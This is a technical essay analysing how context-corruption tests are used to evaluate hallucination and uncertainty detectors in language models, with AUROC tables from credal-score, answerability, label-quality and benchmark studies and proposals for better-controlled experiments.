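The unexplored probability counts towards every group's upper bound because the missing answers could belong to any group. To commit to a group, the system also requires that group's lower probability to be at least the greatest unexplored probability, which is 0.224 here. It commits, and the answer is right. The credal score is one minus the lower probability, or 0.224.

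On these three datasets, the corruption test changes the evidence but not the questions. The researchers used 250 intact and 250 corrupted prompts for each combination of model and open-ended dataset, and the same 500 OpenBookQA questions with and without corruption. They computed error AUROC on intact prompts only, so detecting corrupted passages could not inflate it.

The simplest baselines compared with the credal score are entropy, maximum probability and semantic entropy from the base model, without extra fine-tuning. Two Laplace methods start with one fine-tuned version, estimate which nearby weights are also plausible, and average the predictions from 20 random draws of those weights. The baseline closest to the credal score averages the probabilities of the same five versions and uses the entropy or mutual information as the score. The table shows selected results for Gemma-2-9B.

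| Score | CoQA, errors | CoQA, corruption | TriviaQA, errors | TriviaQA, corruption | OpenBookQA, errors | OpenBookQA, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.850 | 0.568 | 0.866 | 0.538 |
| Semantic entropy (entailment) | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.811 | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.629 |
| Laplace (diagonal) | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.850 | 0.688 | 0.924 | 0.634 |
| Five versions averaged, entropy | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.683 | 0.944 | 0.766 |
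| Five versions averaged, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.854 | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.941 | 0.767 |
| Credal score | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.882 | 0.942 | 0.781 |

On TriviaQA with the passage, base-model entropy and the credal score are equally good at ranking the models' mistakes, both with an error AUROC of 0.850. Their corrupted-input AUROCs are 0.568 and 0.882, respectively, so someone who saw only the corruption test might conclude that entropy barely works as a hallucination detector and that the credal score works well.

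This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the base model and the fine-tuned versions give different answers and make different mistakes. The error AUROCs are also less precise, because the five-version system got only about 43 of the 250 intact TriviaQA questions wrong. With that few errors, an error AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. Neither problem could explain the large gap in corrupted-input AUROC.

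Choosing between two scores by a corruption test can also mean picking the weaker error detector. On CoQA, mutual information detects corruption better than the entropy of the same averaged model (0.854 against 0.830) but detects errors less well (0.723 against 0.806).

### How often the labels agreed

Manchingal and colleagues also report how often the system's best answer was right with intact and corrupted passages. The fifth column below is calculated from these figures using the formula for a perfect error detector, and is not in the paper. The last column shows the credal score's measured corrupted-input AUROC.

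| Reader model | Dataset | Wrong, intact | Wrong, corrupted | Perfect error detector | Credal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | CoQA | 22% | 88% | 0.83 | 0.873 |
| | TriviaQA | 17% | 34% | 0.59 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoQA | 25% | 86% | 0.81 | 0.867 |
| | TriviaQA | 14% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoQA | 26% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.793 |
| | TriviaQA | 24% | 44% | 0.60 | 0.791 |

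The second premise is roughly true for CoQA. Most of its questions depend on the story, so the models were usually wrong without it, and the two labels agree in about four out of five cases.

On TriviaQA, corrupting the context does not reliably make the answer factually wrong. Given the wrong passage, the models still answered 56% to 67% of questions correctly, not much less than the 56% to 77% they achieved closed-book. Labelling every corrupted case a factual hallucination would therefore mislabel most of them. The credal score's AUROC is 0.19 to 0.30 higher than a perfect error detector's would be, so much of what it detects here is not error.

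### Where the credal score loses

The credal score detects corruption better than every baseline on all five datasets for Gemma, but not for the other models. For Llama on TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.844 ranks fourth, behind semantic entropy with entailment and both Laplace methods. For Qwen, it ranks second on both open-ended datasets. The entropy of the five averaged versions scores higher on CoQA (0.797 to 0.793), and their mutual information scores higher on TriviaQA (0.836 to 0.791). Base-model entropy is close to chance for Qwen, at 0.557 on CoQA and 0.528 on TriviaQA.

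The researchers also tried other statistics from the same five versions. One minus the lower probability of the first token, with no grouping by meaning, has the highest AUROC for Gemma on TriviaQA (0.888, compared with 0.683 for the entropy of the averaged versions). For Qwen on CoQA, its AUROC is only 0.691, compared with 0.797 for the entropy. Unexplored probability has the highest AUROC for Qwen on CoQA (0.821) but the lowest of the five-version statistics for Gemma on TriviaQA (0.666).

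Manchingal and colleagues conclude that the separation comes from using several fine-tuned versions, not from the choice of statistic. They consider the credal method's main contribution to be its rule for when to commit to an answer.

### When the system commits

The commitment rule has no threshold to tune, yet on CoQA it leads the systems to commit much less often when passages are corrupted. With intact passages, the Gemma system commits on 47.6% of questions, and 96% of those answers are right. With corrupted passages, it commits on only 3.6%, or nine of 250 questions, and three of the nine are right. The commitment rate falls from 40.4% to 3.6% for Llama and from 30.8% to 7.6% for Qwen.

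The researchers compared the credal system with other methods by setting each method's threshold so that it would answer the same share of intact questions as the credal system. The method using the entropy of the averaged versions still answered up to 8% of corrupted questions, and the one using base-model entropy answered up to 16%. Semantic entropy was zero for most questions, so no threshold could reduce the share it answered to match the credal system's.

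On corrupted CoQA, only 12% of the Gemma system's best answers are right, so it makes sense for the system not to commit. But it also often doesn't commit when its best answer is right. On intact CoQA, it doesn't commit on 52.4% of questions, and the published figures imply that its best answer is right for about 62% of these. On TriviaQA, it commits on 1.2% of intact questions and no corrupted ones, although its best answers are right for 83% of intact questions and 66% of corrupted ones.

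On OpenBookQA, corrupting the supporting fact lowers Gemma's commitment rate from 89.8% to 70.6%. Of the answers it commits to, 96.3% are correct, compared with 98.6% before corruption, and the set of options it returns includes the right one for 95.4% of corrupted questions. The model usually doesn't need the supporting fact to answer correctly, so the lower commitment rate shows that the system responds to a change in the evidence, but not that it avoids many mistakes.

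### Missing evidence and unsupported answers

These studies of wrong answers concern factuality. The label "corrupted" might fit faithfulness errors better, since an answer from memory is unsupported by the passage even if it is true. But faithfulness and missing evidence are also different targets, because a model can give an unsupported answer when the passage contains the right one, or abstain when the passage doesn't.

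*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on both targets with SQuAD 2.0. For hallucination detection, the detector receives the passage, the question and an answer written by Qwen3-4B, and must predict whether the passage supports the answer. For answerability, it receives only the passage and question, and must predict whether the passage is sufficient. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors.

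| Detector | Hallucination | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B's internal states (attention pooling) | 0.753 | 0.879 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.674 | 0.520 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.737 | 0.500 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.777 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, no training | 0.636 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, fine-tuned | 0.870 | 0.957 |

The same type of probe reached 0.753 on hallucination and 0.879 on answerability. ModernBERT, a text classifier, was at chance on answerability but did reasonably well on hallucination. The untrained Qwen3-4B judge was very good at detecting when a passage lacked the answer, but worse than simple token entropy at detecting its own unsupported answers. In this table, a method's success on one target is a poor guide to its success on the other. The table doesn't show how a single fixed score would do on both, because the two tasks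 have different inputs and the trained detectors learned each task from its own labels.

Parchiev and colleagues also used these checks in systems that store an assistant's past conversations and retrieve notes from them to answer questions. They used an answerability check to withhold the 20% of questions with the least adequate notes. They used a faithfulness check to withhold the 20% of answers with the weakest support. The table shows the results for two such systems, Mem0 and LightMem, with GPT-5.4-mini performing the checks on 500 questions for each. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which of the remaining answers were unfaithful.

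| Memory system | Check | Accuracy | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | None | 37.8% | 35.1% |
| | Answerability | 43.5% | 40.9% |
| | Faithfulness | 42.8% | 23.2% |
| LightMem | None | 50.2% | 33.1% |
| | Answerability | 56.5% | 32.6% |
| | Faithfulness | 56.2% | 22.1% |

Both checks improved accuracy by similar amounts, but only the faithfulness check substantially reduced the share of unfaithful answers. With Mem0, the answerability check increased that share, possibly because the model was already abstaining on many of the questions the check removed. If the judge counted those abstentions as faithful, removing them would raise the proportion of unfaithful answers. A detector that identifies missing evidence can still miss most unfaithful answers.

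### Errors in correctness labels

Those who favour corruption labels can reply that correctness labels, which usually come from a script or a judge model, are unreliable too.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, the rule that Li and colleagues used to flag hallucinations. Three people assessed 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. They considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that a GPT-4o-mini judge marked.

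The study measures agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably score higher on a random sample.

The choice of label changed how good the detectors looked. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity (a score based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens) had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels, slightly above semantic entropy's 0.836. With the judge's labels, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.584 and semantic entropy's to 0.729. The paper describes perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but this divides the difference by the lower AUROC, and the fall from the original AUROC is 31%.

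ROUGE penalises long answers even when they are correct. If a detector's score also tends to be higher for long answers, it will match the ROUGE labels because of length rather than correctness. ROUGE labels do not always raise a detector's AUROC, however. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.751 across three datasets with ROUGE labels and 0.760 with the judge's labels.

A reference answer can also be too short to settle whether a longer answer is correct. Suppose the reference is "1475" and the model answers "1475, under Pope Sixtus IV". The addition is true, but a strict labeller will mark the answer as a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention the pope. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. Three models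 had each answered the same 300 questions.

Automatic labels agreed with the human labels much less than a second person did, and many automatic methods erred mainly by labeling correct answers as hallucinations. Changing the judge's instructions from "supported by the reference" to "factually correct" improved agreement in most combinations of judge and answering model. Widely used automatic rules also differ from one another. Valjakka and colleagues list earlier studies that used ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and others that compared numerical representations of the answers.

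The correctness labels in the credal study have similar flaws. The study uses only one reference answer per CoQA question. Manchingal and colleagues inspected 40 development questions where the system had put answers that matched the reference in the same group as answers that did not. In 31 of the 40, the scoring rule had rejected an acceptable answer, such as "Five" when the reference was "5". Some of the 22% to 26% of intact CoQA answers counted as wrong are therefore probably right.

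Even accurate labels can group different kinds of answer as "wrong". Kim and colleagues, who separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty, tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which score answers from zero to one. When the labelling did not invite the model to express uncertainty, the mean score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confident errors that persisted however the researchers phrased the question, and 0.43 for confident errors that some rephrasing corrected. The detectors varied widely, with standard deviations of at least 0.20. If abstentions count as wrong, a detector can raise its error AUROC by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

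The two kinds of label can be compared by treating "corrupted" as an error label that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated to the score, a true error AUROC of $A$ will appear as

$$A_{\text{observed}}=\tfrac12+(1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

With corruption labels, $a$ is the share of corrupted cases answered correctly, $1-e_1$, and $b$ is the share of intact cases answered wrongly, $e_0$, so the multiplier is $e_1-e_0$. For Gemma, it is 0.66 on CoQA and 0.17 on TriviaQA. An error AUROC of 0.85 would therefore appear as 0.73 on CoQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA.

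If 10% of the correctness labels in each group were wrong, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the same detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.78. About 41% of the labels in each group would have to be wrong for them to be as uninformative as the corruption labels on TriviaQA. On CoQA, however, a bad correctness rule could be worse than the corruption label. In the sample from *The Illusion of Progress*, 60% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were right, so the multiplier is at most 0.40.

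The formula is only a guide, because errors in both kinds of label can correlate with the score. ROUGE tends to mislabel long correct answers as wrong, and some scores rise with length. A corruption label counts a correct answer as wrong if the model was given the wrong passage, and a score that rises when the passage doesn't match the question will be high for these answers too. In both cases the observed AUROC can exceed the true one.

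## Other reasons why uncertainty may rise, and how to control for them

The third premise is that uncertainty rises *because* the model is hallucinating. But replacing the story changes several things at once, and some of them could raise uncertainty even if the model never gave a false answer. A high AUROC therefore doesn't confirm the premise, even on CoQA, where most corrupted cases end in wrong answers.

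### An unfamiliar pairing

A reader model's training data rarely pairs a question about the Vatican Library with a story about an old lady's bicycle, and that unfamiliarity alone may flatten the model's probabilities. This explanation is especially plausible for scores that compare several fine-tuned versions of a model. Manchingal and colleagues trained their five versions on each dataset's ordinary examples, so the versions didn't learn a common way to handle a mismatched story and may disagree for that reason alone.

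The same study also tested prompts that had no passage. The researchers replaced the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, and kept the options. With Gemma, the credal score separated these prompts from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.472 for the base model's entropy. The prompts had lost no evidence, so the credal score evidently reflects the mismatch between question and options. But a mismatched question usually has no right option, so the result can't show whether the score rose because the prompt was strange or because it had no right answer.

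An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the library article and adding the bicycle story beside it. The combination is just as strange, but the text still gives the year. If the score rises while the answer remains "1475", the unrelated text caused the increase.

### Length and wording

The replacement article may differ in length from the original, and it may also change how the model phrases its answer. The model can copy "1475" from the original article but may write a full sentence when that article is missing. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer contributes 0.11 to predictive entropy without length correction, while a twelve-token sentence giving the same year contributes 1.26.

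Averaging over tokens removes the difference in this example, but not every effect of length. It is safer to match the stories' lengths, ask for the same short format every time, and report how well answer length alone separates the two groups, since length was a strong detector on RAGTruth.

Even short answers can differ in wording. In the Diwali example from the credal study, one of the five versions gave "special" a probability of 0.245 and "Special" 0.666. Together they contribute 0.62 to the entropy of the first token, whereas a single candidate with their combined probability of 0.911 would contribute 0.08. Capitalisation therefore added more than 0.5 to the entropy, although both tokens begin the same answer.

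Corruption can also raise uncertainty by removing the phrase that the model would have copied, which spreads probability across different wordings of the same answer. Grouping answers by meaning or using multiple-choice questions controls for this. If the rise disappears under either control, it probably came from variation in phrasing rather than uncertainty about the facts.

### Lost evidence, same answer

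Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1475, a probability of 0.95 when its context is the right article and 0.70 when its context is an unrelated story, with the remaining probability on one other year. The entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.61, even though the most likely answer is correct both times. The increase is appropriate, but it isn't a sign of a factuality error.

The control is to ask the question closed-book. If $U$ is the uncertainty score, the rise in a corruption test splits into two parts:

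$$U_{\text{irrelevant}}-U_{\text{correct}}=(U_{\text{none}}-U_{\text{correct}})+(U_{\text{irrelevant}}-U_{\text{none}}).$$

The first part is the effect of losing the evidence, and the second is the effect of adding irrelevant text. Soudani and colleagues published the figures needed for this calculation. They gave Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, with no document, the right document or a randomly drawn one. The first three columns of numbers show mean predictive entropy. The last two are results of the formula and are not in the paper.

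| Reader model | Dataset | Right document | No document | Random document | Evidence lost | Random text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat 7B | NQ-Open | 1.19 | 1.98 | 1.92 | +0.79 | −0.06 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.42 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| | PopQA | 0.34 | 1.29 | 1.11 | +0.95 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.28 | +0.66 | −0.70 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.08 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
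| | PopQA | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.94 | +1.00 | −0.57 |

On NQ-Open and PopQA, random text lowered entropy compared with no document. For Mistral on NQ-Open, mean entropy was slightly lower with random text than with the right document. Random text added to the rise in entropy only on TriviaQA, and it added more than the loss of evidence did only for Llama2.

The split between the effect of lost evidence and the effect of random text is uncertain because the prompts differed in more than the document. The prompt without a document only asked for an answer, while the prompts with one said that the model "MUST" answer, in at most ten tokens, from either the document or memory. That instruction may have lowered entropy on its own, which would make the effect of lost evidence look too large and the effect of random text too negative. The comparison between right and random documents is safer, since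 both used the same instruction.

### Abstention

When the context is an unrelated story, a good response is often to say that the text does not give the year. This abstention counts as a positive case, so if the detector rightly gives it a low score, the corrupted-input AUROC falls. The same happens with the unanswerable questions from QuAC.

The size of the reduction is easy to calculate, because AUROC is an average over the corrupted cases. If the model abstains on a share $r$ of them, then

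$$A=(1-r)A_{\text{answered}}+r\,A_{\text{abstained}},$$

where $A_{\text{answered}}$ and $A_{\text{abstained}}$ are the AUROCs for separating each kind of corrupted case from the intact ones. Suppose these are 0.85 and 0.20. With no abstentions the AUROC is 0.85, with 50% it is 0.53, and with 80% it is 0.33. The model has become safer and the score has behaved correctly, yet the result looks worse than chance. In Setiawan's tests with an explicit instruction to abstain, $r$ was at least 0.99 when the evidence was missing.

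Hesitation has the opposite effect. If half of the sampled responses say "1475" and half say that the text doesn't give the year, semantic entropy is 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if half said "1475" and half said "1820". In the first case every response is acceptable, and in the second half of them are false. With answers grouped by meaning, and all abstentions in one group, the entropy can be divided exactly:

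$$H = H_b(a) + (1-a)\,H_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $a$ is the probability of abstaining, $H_b(a)=-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$ is the uncertainty about whether to answer, and $H_{\text{answer}}$ is the entropy among the answers when the model does answer. The 0.69 comes entirely from $H_b$ in the first case and entirely from $H_{\text{answer}}$ in the second. Reporting the two terms separately would show when a rise comes from uncertainty about whether to answer.

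As a model learns to abstain more reliably, $H_b$ first rises and then falls, from 0.33 when the model abstains 10% of the time to 0.69 at 50% and 0.10 at 98%. A new model or instruction can therefore change the AUROC of a corruption test without changing how well the score identifies false answers.

Manchingal and colleagues observed confident refusals in a separate test of 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 250 ordinary instructions from Dolly. The commitment rates below come from their five-version systems, and the mean entropies are for the first token of the base models' replies.

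| Reader model | Committed, harmful | Committed, ordinary | Entropy, harmful | Entropy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 30.4% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.2% | 38.4% | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 22.8% | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The answers the systems committed to on harmful requests were refusals. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which makes the same opening the most likely one in every version. Entropy was therefore lowest on the prompts an operator might most want to flag, and its AUROC would be below 0.5 in a test that treated harmful requests as the positives. The researchers conclude that neither commitment nor an uncertainty score can be used to detect harmful requests.

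The example is a limited model of missing evidence. Qwen's system committed to a refusal on only a third of the harmful requests, so we can be less confident that refusals explain its low base-model entropy. The harmful and ordinary prompts are also unmatched, and an ordinary instruction often has many acceptable opening words, which raises first-token entropy. Safety refusals also have a standard opening, whereas a model may have many ways of saying that a story doesn't answer a question.

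Confident abstention might also explain a strange result from Soudani and colleagues. One of their scores, EigV, roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral on PopQA, its mean was 4.18 with no document but 1.08 with either the right document or a random one. With random documents, Mistral may have repeated one wrong answer ten times, or said each time that the document didn't help. Their exact-match scoring would mark both as wrong, so only a separate label for abstentions could distinguish them.

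### What a sound score should do

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms for how uncertainty should respond when the model receives a document. Besides the three for answers that stay the same, there are two for answers that change. Uncertainty should fall if the document contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, and rise if it supports the old answer and contradicts the new one. They derive these two axioms from the principle that wrong answers should have higher uncertainty than right ones.

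All five axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. A doctored library article that changes the answer from 1475 to 1575 contradicts the old answer and supports the new one. Under the axioms as worded, uncertainty should then fall, but they don't apply because the article is false. The axioms also don't cover a case central to corruption tests, in which an unrelated story changes the answer from 1475 to 1820 without supporting or contradicting either year. They don't cover abstention either.

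The next table applies the same reasoning to those cases, for a score meant to flag factuality errors. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it reliably gives that answer without supporting context.

| Context | Question the model knows | Question it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | High if it guesses, low if it abstains |
| Correct | At or below the closed-book level | Low, because the text supplies the answer |
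| Irrelevant | About the closed-book level | High if it guesses, low if it abstains |
| Misleading | Higher, because memory and text conflict | Probably low, though the answer is wrong |

An uncertainty score should be high in only some of the corrupted cells, so even a perfectly sound score would not reach a corrupted-input AUROC of 1. The last cell describes the best a score can do, which falls short of the ideal because the model has no reason to doubt the text.

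A score meant to detect faithfulness errors rather than factual errors should be high when a model is given an irrelevant text and answers a familiar question from memory, and low whenever the model repeats a misleading text. Experimenters therefore have to choose which kind of error they want to detect before deciding which result counts as a success.

### Rises without errors, and errors without rises

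Soudani and colleagues checked existing scores against their axioms and found that uncertainty usually fell when the model was given a document, whether or not the answer improved. For Llama2 on PopQA with an ordinary search system, semantic entropy fell, as the axioms require, for 94% of the questions where the document turned a wrong answer into a right one. It should have risen where the document turned a right answer into a wrong one, but it did so for only 29% of those questions, and its mean across them fell from 4.19 to 3.41.

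That is strong evidence against a general link between hallucination and rising uncertainty. On TriviaQA, however, predictive entropy did rise as it should, from 0.89 to 1.36, when retrieval changed Llama2's answers from right to wrong.

Adding a random document to the context can raise a model's uncertainty without changing its answer. On TriviaQA questions where the answer stayed the same, mean predictive entropy rose from 0.87 to 1.16 for Llama2 and from 0.66 to 0.78 for Mistral. The document cannot have caused a new factuality error in these cases, because the answers were the same. On NQ-Open, though, Mistral's entropy fell from 2.23 to 1.78 on unchanged answers, so irrelevant text can also lower the score.

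The researchers also tried correcting the scores. Their correction multiplies each score by

$$1.20-0.05\,E-0.05\,R_1-0.90\,R_2,$$

where $E$ measures whether the answers with and without the document agree, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the document supports the old and new answers. All three run from zero to one. These weights belong to the most successful version, which uses a fact-checking model called MiniCheck to measure support. For Llama2 with the same search system, it raised the error AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-Open, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

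Most of the weight is on $R_2$, so the correction mainly adds a check of whether the document supports the answer. This check is useful if the document is true. If a doctored article fully supports the false answer 1575 and gives no support to 1475, the multiplier is 0.30, and the correction removes 70% of the model's uncertainty about the false answer.

### Matched conditions

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow et al., 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that controls for several of the rival explanations. It has 1,000 questions that a model can answer without a passage. Each appears in four versions, with no added context, a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. The question, the answer format and the right answer stay the same.

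The hints imitate sources such as forum replies, search results and lecture notes. For each question, the correct hint matches the misleading one in style, type of source and approximate level of confidence. The irrelevant text has a similar length and framing but must not mention either answer or any decisive number or name. One annotator wrote the versions and a second checked them for leaks and ambiguity.

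GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of the questions correctly with no hint, 96.1% with irrelevant text, 98.5% with a correct hint and 86.1% with a misleading one. Qwen3-4B answered 94.5%, 92.6%, 98.1% and 62.5% correctly in the same conditions. The irrelevant text removed no evidence and hardly changed either model's average accuracy, so an uncertainty score that rose sharply in that condition would be reacting mostly to the text and not to additional errors. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy but not uncertainty, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

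In their tests, a misleading hint turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10.5% of the questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly without a hint, and on 35.0% of those that Qwen3-4B had. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability in the models' answers. Repeating the count with irrelevant text in place of the hint would show how many. The scoring program marks any answer it cannot parse as wrong, so the errors probably include abstentions.

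To make models more resistant to misleading hints, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading cases. This raised its accuracy with misleading hints from 54.4% to 63.3%, but reduced its accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%. A test with only misleading hints would have shown only the improvement. Similarly, a detector whose score rises with any unfamiliar text can look good if the test never includes such text alongside the right evidence.

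### A better-controlled test

MIST questions need no passage, so a test of reading from context requires some extra versions. For the library question, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Sample perhaps 20 closed-book answers to find out how reliably the model knows the year.
2. Write versions with the right article, the right article plus more true text about the library, the right article plus an unrelated story, the unrelated story alone, a related article without the date, and a doctored article. Match the added texts in length and style.
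3. Give every version the same instruction, answer format and permission to abstain, including the version without any text.
4. Repeat the versions that contain an unrelated story with about ten different stories.
5. Label every answer as right, wrong or abstained, and record separately whether the text supports it.
6. Subtract the scores question by question, and report the results separately for each type of corruption and each label.

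The results for one question might look like this:

| Version | Entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right article | 0.20 | 1475 |
| Right article plus more text on the library | 0.22 | 1475 |
| Right article plus unrelated story | 0.35 | 1475 |
| No text | 0.61 | 1475 |
| Unrelated story | 0.75 | 1475 |
| Doctored article | 0.33 | 1575 |

An ordinary corruption test would show only that uncertainty rose from 0.20 to 0.75, which would count as a success. Based on the closed-book result, 0.41 of that rise is due to the lost evidence and 0.14 to the unrelated story. When the right article is also in the context, the unrelated story adds a similar 0.13 compared with library text of the same length. None of the rise comes from a factuality error, since the answer is right throughout, and the only false answer has lower uncertainty than three of the right ones.

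The repeated stories allow a more direct test of the third premise. If some of the ten leave the answer at 1475 and others change it to a wrong year, the experimenter can compare the scores in the two groups. Both groups have the same question and only irrelevant stories, so if the premise holds, scores should be higher where the answer is wrong. The stories that cause errors may still differ from the rest, for example by containing more dates, but this comparison rules out far more alternative explanations than comparing intact with corrupted prompts.

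### Tracing the score to words in the prompt

Another approach is to identify which words in the prompt produce the uncertainty. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) does this for credal width, the score that Mubashar and colleagues used in their corruption test. If formatting or the order of the options produced most of the width on a corrupted prompt, the width would be hard to interpret as doubt about the library's opening year.

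Their method gradually changes the numerical representations of other prompts into those of the prompt under study, measuring at points along the way how sensitive the width is to each token. It then combines these sensitivities to assign each token a share of the difference in width between the starting prompts and the prompt under study.

The researchers applied the method to 100 medical exam questions with each of two models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, which they had trained to choose among four options. To check the rankings, they set the representation of the top-ranked token to zero. On a scale from zero to one, this changed the width by an average of 0.038 more than zeroing a random token for SmolLM3, and 0.045 more for Llama 2. The method therefore finds tokens that affect the width, though not necessarily tokens that carry medical evidence.

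They did not test swapped passages, but they compared four pairs of invented medical questions with and without a test result that distinguished the possible diagnoses. Removing the result raised the width by 0.48 to 0.63. An audit later found that the order of the answers gave the model a shortcut, so although the increase looks like a response to missing evidence, the model may not have relied on the result in the intended way.

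The same pairs also show that the width can be sensitive to layout. The method needs both prompts to have the same length, so the researchers shifted and padded the shorter one. In one pair, adding the test result lowered the width by 0.479 with the original prompts, but raised it by 0.003 when compared with the shifted and padded prompt. Experimenters who pad passages to equal length should check whether the padding itself changes the score.

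Rescaling can also change the width. These models assign a value to each set of answers, then divide all the values by their total if they sum to more than one. Suppose the set {B, C} and answer A both start at 0.6. The width for C is then 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the initial value for A rises to 0.9, the width for C falls to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, even though the initial value for {B, C} hasn't changed. This rescaling occurred on at least 95.8% of the test questions in every version of the models.

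Credal width was also a fairly weak detector of the models' own mistakes, with an error AUROC of 0.634 for SmolLM3 and 0.598 for Llama 2. One minus the probability of the chosen answer did better for both models, at 0.680 and 0.671.

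## Whether results carry over to hallucinations in ordinary use

Even if a corruption test controls for length, wording and abstention, and every answer is checked by hand, its result still comes from deliberately corrupted contexts. The fourth premise is that a score that works on these cases will also work on the errors models make in ordinary use.

### Where the errors come from

Belikova and Rykov divide hallucination benchmarks into three kinds by the origin of their errors. A *natural* benchmark, such as RAGTruth, collects the answers models give in the intended task, and annotators then look for hallucinations. A *semi-natural* benchmark also contains errors that a model made itself, but its builders changed or selected the conditions to make errors more likely. PsiloQA withholds the context that its questions require, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to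 cause failures. A *synthetic* benchmark creates the hallucinations or the bad evidence directly. FAVA-Bench inserts factual errors into text, and FaithEval constructs passages that contradict themselves, contradict known facts or lack the answer.

Context corruption fits two of these definitions, semi-natural and synthetic. If a model reads the story about the old lady's bicycle and says that the Vatican Library opened in 1820, the model produced the error itself, as in a semi-natural benchmark. But the experimenter constructed the evidence, and Belikova and Rykov count FaithEval as synthetic even though the models tested on it write their own answers. Their examples suggest that withholding the library article would be semi-natural and supplying a version without the date would be synthetic, although the model lacks the same fact in both cases.

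In a corruption test, the context is artificial, but the model generates the answer itself. The label is artificial only if the experimenter marks every corrupted case as a hallucination without checking the answers.

Uncertainty scores depend heavily on who wrote the answer. HaluEval supplies hallucinated responses that were generated for the benchmark. A model reading such a response may give it a low probability just because it would never have written it, and a score based on that probability would seem better at detecting hallucinations than it is. Corruption tests avoid this problem because the model being tested writes the answers itself, which is an advantage over inserting errors into finished text.

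Contexts also vary in how artificial they are. A related passage without the answer is realistic if a search system returned it for that question, but hardly any search system would return the bicycle story. An experimenter can therefore bring a corruption test closer to ordinary use by choosing more realistic passages, while still controlling what the model reads.

### The mix of errors

Belikova and Rykov write a detector's result as an average over the cases in a benchmark:

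$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\bigl[\mu_B(\hat\ell,\ell)\bigr].$$

Each case consists of an input $x$, an output $y$, the available evidence $E$ and a correct label $\ell$. The detector $d$ predicts the label $\hat\ell$, and the benchmark measures success with $\mu_B$. The result depends as much on the distribution of cases, $D_B$, as on the detector.

For error AUROC, this dependence is easy to calculate. If a share $w_k$ of the errors are of kind $k$, and $A_k$ is the AUROC for separating that kind from the right answers, then

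$$A=\sum_k w_k A_k.$$

The following example uses invented figures for two scores, A and B.

| Kind of error | AUROC, score A | AUROC, score B | Share in corruption test | Share in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing when the evidence is missing | 0.90 | 0.75 | 80% | 20% |
| Copying a false or inapplicable passage | 0.40 | 0.60 | 10% | 20% |
| Misreading a good passage | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10% | 60% |

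Score A has a higher AUROC than the other score in the corruption test (0.82 against 0.73) but a lower one in ordinary use (0.62 against 0.69). The ranking reverses only because the mix of errors is different. Each score is as good at detecting any given kind of error in ordinary use as it is in the test.

Correct answers also differ between the two settings. In a corruption test, most of them may come from passages that state the answer plainly, so the model's uncertainty is low. In ordinary use, a model often answers correctly from memory or incomplete evidence, and its uncertainty may be higher. Higher uncertainty on correct answers would lower every $A_k$, even if the errors were the same.

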